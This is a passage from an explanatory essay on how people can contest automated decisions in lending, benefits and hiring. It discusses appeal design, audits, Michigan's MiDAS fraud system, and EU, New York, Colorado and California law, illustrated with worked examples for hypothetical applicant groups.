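A back payment can compensate people who win an appeal for the time they lost. At the earlier costs of $5,000 for a refusal that stands and $1,000 for one that the lender reverses, and again leaving out failed appeals, the average loss per good payer is $616 in E and $920 in F. If the lender pays $1,000 to everyone who wins, the averages fall to $520 and $900. The gap widens from $304 to $380 because 48 people in E receive a payment and only ten in F do.

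Back payment still gives people more reason to appeal. The Chicago owner who could save $340 a year by cutting an assessment by 10% would gain little for an appeal that takes several evenings. If a win also refunded the three previous years, it would bring $1,360. With an even chance of winning, the expected gain would rise from $170 to $680.

To narrow the gap, the institution has to look for everyone affected by the same fault and pay them whether or not they complained. This is practical when one cause, such as a bad data feed, explains many errors, but it doesn't work when reviewers have to judge each refusal separately.

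### Whether human review adds mistakes

Review and appeals are only worth having if the reviewer is right more often than the system. The legal scholar Aziz Huq questions whether reviewers are in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. He cites research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, which found that adding human judgement to even a simple statistical tool tends to produce more mistakes.

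Huq also expects appeals to favour families with money. When the pandemic led to exams being cancelled in 2020, International Baccalaureate and British A-level students received grades based partly on statistical predictions. If a formula favours rich schools, wealthy students can contest grades they think are too low, while nobody contests those that are too high. Appeals then leave the inflated grades in place and add some undeserved increases.

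For E and F, appeals correct 58 wrongful refusals, but 180 people whom the lender rightly refused also appeal. Appeals therefore increase the total number of mistakes only if reviewers grant more than 32% of those unfounded appeals. Meehl's finding also concerns people and formulas judging similar information, whereas a good appeal brings facts the formula did not have. Huq's objection applies to reviewers who only reread the same file.

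His test case is MiDAS, the system Michigan introduced in October 2013 to handle unemployment claims. State law imposed large fines for fraud, and the agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million. Between 2013 and 2015 the system labelled 40,195 claims as fraudulent without staff involvement, and about 85% of those labels were false. When staff worked with the system, about 44% of the fraud findings were false.

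Huq is too harsh in calling the second figure not much better than flipping a coin. If one claimant in 20 were committing fraud, accusing people at random would be wrong 95% of the time, so 44% is much better than chance. But a 44% error rate is still terrible for accusations that carry a heavy fine. The figures also don't measure how much the staff helped, since the staff may have handled different cases.

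MiDAS more strongly supports Huq's other point, that individual appeals are a poor way to find a fault in the system itself. If 85% of its accusations were false, a random check of 20 accusations would have turned up about 17 false ones. Huq therefore prefers a right to be judged by a well-calibrated tool, enforced by mandatory audits or an ombudsman. Auditors would look at how a system distributes its errors and require its designers to justify their choices.

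An audit can prevent future false accusations, but someone still has to cancel the existing ones and return the money collected because of them. In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had falsely accused. An audit based on averages can also miss an individual error, such as a file that contains someone else's debts.

### The case for a right to contest

The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in 2021 that people need both system-wide safeguards, such as audits and impact assessments, and an individual right to contest decisions, including those made by private companies. American proposals for regulating AI had concentrated on the system-wide safeguards. Kaminski and Urban saw the chance to challenge a decision with serious effects as a core principle of the rule of law. Their argument rests on what each person is owed, so evidence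 that richer people use the right more often is a stronger objection to a particular design of the right than to the right itself.

Existing systems for contesting decisions differ in two ways. Some set fixed rules, while others leave institutions to meet a general standard. Some only guarantee a procedure, while others also define what counts as a successful challenge. The American rules for credit card disputes are detailed. A cardholder has 60 days to report a billing error in writing, the card company must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and it can't collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The EU's data protection law largely leaves each company to design its own process.

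The credit card rules also address the cost of waiting. Cardholders don't need savings to get through a dispute, so poor and rich customers can both afford to complain. Similarly, an agency that is about to cut someone's benefits can keep paying until the review is over. This is harder to do for a refused loan, because a lender can't lend provisionally without taking the risk it was trying to avoid.

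### What an institution would have to record

To tell whether any of these remedies works, an institution needs the final false negative rate for each group. For every refusal, it would have to record the person's group, the reason, when it sent the notice, whether the person contested the decision, whether anyone helped them, and how and when the case ended. Even complete records would not show which uncontested refusals were wrong.

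The institution can fill in the missing cases by re-examining a random sample of the refusals that still stand, contested or not, and investigating each as thoroughly as if a lawyer had brought it. In F, about 536 refusals stand after appeals, and 90 of them are wrongful. A sample of 100 would include about 17 wrongful refusals, which scales up to about 90. Adding the 410 good payers who have loans gives 500 good payers in total, so the final false negative rate is 90 in 500, or 18%.

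Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. With 100 re-examinations in each group, the estimate would typically fall between about 12% and 23% for F and between 5% and 15% for E. A large institution could settle the question by re-examining several hundred refusals per group, but a small one might have to re-examine most of its refusals.

The method suits decisions where the right answer can already be found. A benefits agency can check a claimant's wages, but a lender would have to lend to some refused applicants and wait to see whether they repaid. If it lent to 100 of the people in F whose refusals stand, about 17 would repay and 83 would default. These loans would cost the lender about a fifth of what it earned from its first decisions in F.

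The institution also has to know who belongs to which group. American lenders generally may not ask applicants their race or sex except on mortgage applications. EU law gives special protection to data on race and health. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments that took effect in July 2026 extended the legal basis for using such data to detect bias.

### The right to contest in European law

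Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't specify them.

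Many credit decisions used to fall outside the rule on "solely" automated decisions because a loan officer signed them off. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. In 2025 the court ruled that an Austrian woman, whom a phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check, was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, clear enough for her to contest the result.

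The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them and override their output, and must examine their training data for bias. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to competent staff. Developers must also describe, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups.

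Most of this is not yet in force. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

Under Article 86 of the act, someone who suffers an adverse decision based on a standalone high-risk system has the right to ask the organisation that used it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't give them a right to have the decision changed. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 comes later, so the postponement doesn't formally cover it. But the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so the right probably has little effect before December 2027.

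### Hiring audits and disparate impact in the United States

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex and racial or ethnic group, which is the share of the group's candidates whom the tool moves forward. Dividing that rate by the rate of the group with the highest one gives the impact ratio. The employer must publish the impact ratios, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

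The impact ratio compares groups' acceptance rates, as demographic parity does, so it can disagree with equalized odds. Groups C and D had equal error rates, but their acceptance rates were 52% and 38%. Their impact ratio of 0.73 would fail the four-fifths rule, a traditional American benchmark that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. E and F have a ratio of 1 at the first decision and about 0.91 after appeals, so they would pass even if the final decisions were audited, despite the gap in their final false negative rates.

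The four-fifths rule is part of disparate impact law, under which a neutral practice can be illegal if it harms one group more and the employer can't justify it as necessary for the job. In Executive Order 14281, of 23 April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact. The order left the statutes and court rulings unchanged, so employees can still sue under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and tenants under the Fair Housing Act. They have to do so without federal help, so it matters more whether they can find a lawyer.

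In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court considered whether a fair final result can excuse an unequal first decision. A state agency used a written test for promotions that 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed. It then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The agency argued that this result excused the test, but the Court disagreed because the law protects each person the test excluded. By that reasoning, an employer could not defend an unequal first decision by showing that appeals had evened out the result.

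### Colorado and California from January 2027

Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024. It required companies to assess a system's impact before using it, every year afterwards, and within 90 days of a substantial change. The law never took effect. The AI company xAI sued to block it, and a federal court stayed enforcement on 27 April 2026, as the National Law Review reports. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May, whose duties start on 1 January 2027.

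The new act drops the impact assessments and focuses on what happens after a refusal. If an automated system materially influenced an important decision that went against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. The person can ask the company to correct inaccurate data and to provide "meaningful human review", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable" for the review. The notices must be reasonably accessible to people with disabilities or limited English, which should help with one of the obstacles that housing applicants near Boston faced.

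The right to correct data doesn't extend to predictions or scores, so it wouldn't help the 160 good payers in group B, whose records contained no mistakes. They would have to rely on human review. The first draft of the detailed rules, Colorado Attorney General's *ADMT Chatbot Act Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, required a company that refused someone over missing information to say what was missing. But the company could ignore whatever the applicant then sent, such as payslips, until she formally asked for a review, which she might not know she had to do.

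According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the same draft would have required the reviewer to be independent where feasible, to have the power to override the decision and to work without automated help. The company would have had 45 days to finish the review and, where possible, would have had to suspend the refusal until then.

Business groups objected, and the attorney general issued a revised draft in October. It keeps the January start date, with an assurance that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that this assurance is not binding. Even so, the assurance suggests that an isolated failure to review a refusal is unlikely to lead to a penalty.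 Only the attorney general can enforce the act's notice and review duties, and the act creates no new right to sue.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. A covered business must either let people opt out of automated decision-making or offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the result, with some exceptions for hiring and admissions (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The rules cover only larger businesses and those that deal heavily in personal data, and only systems that decide without real human involvement. Colorado's act also covers systems that assist a human decision maker.

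### Who counts the appeals

The audit rules apply to the system's own output. New York's auditors look at whom the tool selected, and developers in the EU have to test their systems before selling them. The EU also requires developers to monitor high-risk systems after sale but, as *Fairness Drift* points out, doesn't specify what should trigger a new review. None of these rules requires an audit of the decisions that stand after appeals.

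Article 22 gives people a right to contest a decision but doesn't require anyone to report how many do so or how many succeed. In Colorado, companies must keep records for three years, but only those reasonably necessary to show that they complied. The text published by the Colorado General Assembly also requires the attorney general to publish an annual report, beginning in 2028, that counts lawsuits and warnings to companies but not reviews of decisions.

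The detailed rules could change this a little. The August draft included a duty to document human reviews, and SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, asked in its *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Draft Rules* (2026) that ordinary business records be enough to meet it. A company with records of its reviews could work out who asks for review and who wins, but the act doesn't require it to add up the results.

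The EU's Digital Services Act is an exception. It requires all but the smallest online platforms to publish how many complaints they receive about their moderation decisions, how long they take to answer and how many decisions they reverse. American marketplace health insurers also report totals, including the figures on refused claims cited earlier. Neither set of figures includes the race, sex or income of the people who complained.
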